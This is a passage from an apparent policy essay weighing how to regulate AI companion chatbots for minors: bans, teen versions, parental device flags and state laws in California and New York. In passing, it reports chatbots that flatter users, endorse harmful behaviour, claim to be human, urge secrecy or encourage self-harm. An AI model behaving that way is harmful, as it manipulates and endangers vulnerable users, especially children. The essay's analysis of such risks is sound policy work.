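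Opponents reply that exclusion raises both s and h. *False GUARD*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that only responsible American companies would obey a ban, so teenagers would lose the safest systems and find foreign services and unmoderated models more attractive. The objection is serious when a ban covers one service or when regulators can't reach the rest. It is weaker if the law also makes app stores and search engines drop services that ignore the ban, because minors then have fewer alternatives. It also assumes that the companies that would comply are safe enough for minors to keep using, which Common Sense Media disputes.

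The group is less absolute on legislation than in its advice to parents. In 2025 it backed a California bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companions from minors "unless they have guardrails to protect against harm", according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Critics called it a ban, with some justification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes AB 1064 as covering any companion "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful behaviour. A company can rarely promise that a language model is incapable of such behaviour, so a strict reading could have kept every companion from minors.

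Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, which they dropped after other child-safety groups objected to its content and the process. By then Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, was saying in a statement published by the New York State Senate that no one under 18 should use "unsafe" companions. In May he praised another California bill for targeting the design of chatbots (Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026)). This may be a softer position or just practical politics. Bans and design rules are compatible in any case, because some minors will get around any ban, and safer design protects them.

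### A safer version for minors

*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), by researchers from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, considers what could replace laws written for pornography sites. Many such laws in the United States apply once about a third of a site's material is pornographic. A chatbot has no stock of material to measure because it writes each reply on request.

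They discuss requiring a separate version for under-18s, or keeping a single product and adjusting its filters to the user's verified age. They also describe risk-based regulation, in which companies test their models and publish how they address foreseeable harms. They don't endorse any of these options, remain sceptical of age-assurance laws in general, and expect a mixture in practice.

A teen version gives minors a reason to stay where the company knows their age. Suppose it is half as harmful as the original, and that of 100 minors moved into it, 60 stay, 15 get into the adult version, 15 go to a service twice as harmful and 10 stop. Harm falls from 100 to 75, compared with 90 under exclusion. But if the teen version were more than three-quarters as harmful as the original, exclusion would do better, even though more minors would leave for worse services.

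The NYU researchers note that minors may find the restricted product inferior and go elsewhere. Supporters of the restricted product can answer that shutting minors out completely gives them an even stronger reason to leave. A version labelled as suitable for teenagers could also attract minors who would never otherwise have tried a companion. In this example, 50 newcomers per 100 existing users would cancel the gain.

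California has chosen something close to this policy. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, imposes time limits for minors and requires safety plans, and that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The version before the Assembly committee in July limited a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and required the service to delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. Only a parent could change these defaults.

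Hard time limits probably help a teenager who would otherwise lose track of time and keep chatting past midnight, but they also give the heaviest users a daily reason to open a second account.

Technology companies tend to prefer this approach to excluding minors, although they dispute the details. Lecher reports that OpenAI said the law combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of business groups, also welcomed the general approach of the parallel bill AB 2023, which gives young people access with different levels of protection. A teen version lets companies keep their young users, so their support isn't much evidence that it is safer.

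### Parents, device flags and narrower rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, wants neither a ban nor age checks for everyone. Under the alternative proposed in its paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), companies would disclose when a chatbot's answers contain paid content and have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Parents would get better controls over things like time, privacy and some companions' daily login rewards.

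The plan's main restriction is a "child flag" that a parent could switch on when setting up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the user if it was on. Adults would not have to prove their age. Unlike Apple's current age signal, the flag would also reach websites.

Ambrose's best argument is that families differ. A 16-year-old who uses a chatbot to practise conversation and a lonely 11-year-old who can't stop talking to it need different rules, and a parent can tell them apart better than a legislature can. Ambrose also notes that children often get around bans and can escape time limits by opening extra accounts or using a friend's.

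The same evasion would weaken the flag, because a child using a parent's unflagged phone looks like an adult to the service. A larger problem is that the flag might cover few minors. If parents set it for 30% of the minors on a service, and everything else matched the main example, total harm would fall by only 3%. The parents who set it might also be those who already supervise their children most closely.

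Ambrose could reply that the flag would work better on the minors it reached, since it would still apply when they switched services. With r and s both at 0.1, a flag covering 30% of minors would reduce harm by 21%, more than a block on one service would if it covered 80% of them. This depends on small foreign services obeying the flag, which they have the least reason to do. Turning the flag on by default for any device bought for a child would raise coverage, but it would somewhat weaken the idea that parents choose.

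Some experts favour a stronger role for parents. Children and Screens, an organisation that studies digital media and child development, polled its council of nine experts, who voted 7–2 in favour of requiring parental permission before anyone under 18 can use a companion platform. Unlike the flag, a consent rule protects children whose parents do nothing, but it needs an age check.

Ambrose is less convincing on flattery. The report argues against banning sycophantic replies (those that tell users what they want to hear) partly because research shows that users prefer them, but that preference may be part of the problem. The California committee cites a Stanford study in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single flattering conversation also made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, and they trusted the flattering chatbot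 more.

### Making every version safer

All three policies leave some minors using the adult product, so total harm under each depends partly on how harmful that product is. In the 8% example, a service starts with 1,000 minors, of whom the block misses 200 and another 240 get back in. Making the adult version 20% less harmful would increase the fall in total harm from 8% to about 17%, without a more accurate age check. If the services that minors moved to also became 20% less harmful, the fall would be about 26%.

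New York's law does part of this. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lets a company offer "unsafe" features only to users whom it has checked and found not to be minors. These features include claiming to be human, encouraging secrecy and producing sexually explicit material. Everyone else gets a version without them, so a company that doesn't check ages has to run the safer version for all users. California Assembly's *AB 2023 (Wicks and Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), as it stood in April, gave companies a similar choice between checking ages and applying the protections to everyone.

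This protects minors who never take an age check better than those who pass one by mistake. Maya, the invented 15-year-old using her mother's phone, would get the safer version if nobody had verified the account, but the unrestricted version if her mother had already passed the check.

The restrictions burden adults and limit useful features. New York's list also covers flattery, personal opinions, and the use of personal or health information that the user gave in an earlier session. A chatbot that helps a student with dyslexia might therefore be unable to use that information in later sessions unless the student could prove they were an adult. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that the law in effect creates an age gate for all users, and that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose most if companies withdrew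 their tools. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, also questioned how anyone will tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Much of the difficulty comes from grouping very different features together. Hardly any adult would miss a chatbot that encourages self-harm or urges them to hide their conversations from a doctor, so companies could remove those behaviours from every version. But many adults use companions for romance and long memory. A law could ban the harmful behaviours outright and require an age check only for romance and long memory. Minors whom the check missed could still have a companion that says it loves them, but it would no longer encourage self-harm.

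### Rights that a harm count leaves out

In the model, filtering a chatbot's replies could produce the same total harm as sending every conversation to a parent. The difference would matter a great deal to a teenager with hostile parents. Ambrose makes this point against the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that would collect logs of children's chats.

Children also have a claim to information. UNICEF (2026), using data from ten countries, estimates that at least 20 million children have used AI and that more than 2 million, or one in ten, ask it for advice about things that worry them. Those figures cover AI in general. Chatbots can give bad advice, but a restriction broad enough to include assistants could take away the only source of advice that some of these children use. In UNICEF's *From principles to practice*, participants said that bans and other safety-led approaches don't fully account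 for access to information and participation.

Children's rights are compatible with some limits. CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* counts safety and health, along with privacy and access to information, among the rights that badly designed AI can undermine. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) calls for regulation that prevents harm instead of reacting to it. Under a children's-rights approach, a restriction should be no broader than its purpose requires. Blocking sexual role-play for a 13-year-old easily meets that standard, but blocking a 17-year-old from every chatbot that can discuss feelings is probably too broad.

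American law takes a different approach. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has circulated model age-check legislation, told Transformer in *Child safety vs privacy* that the Supreme Court tends to see children's free-speech rights as flowing through their parents. On that view, a parent's consent largely settles whether a child should have access. If the right belongs to the child, a parent's refusal can infringe it, and a 17-year-old may need some access that a parent can't veto.

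Free-speech advocates also argue that a chatbot's emotional replies are speech. One of them, quoted in Research Money's *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots?*, compared restricting such replies to letting children watch documentaries but not action films. The comparison is only partly apt, since a chatbot, unlike a film, can respond to what a particular child says about being lonely and urge that child to stay.

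The three policies do the least about the right to participate. None of Ambrose's 18 recommendations is to ask children what the rules should be, and California's defaults leave the decisions to parents. Consulting minors would also be a first step toward estimating r and s before a law took effect, because teenagers could say which limits they would accept and which would make them switch to another service.
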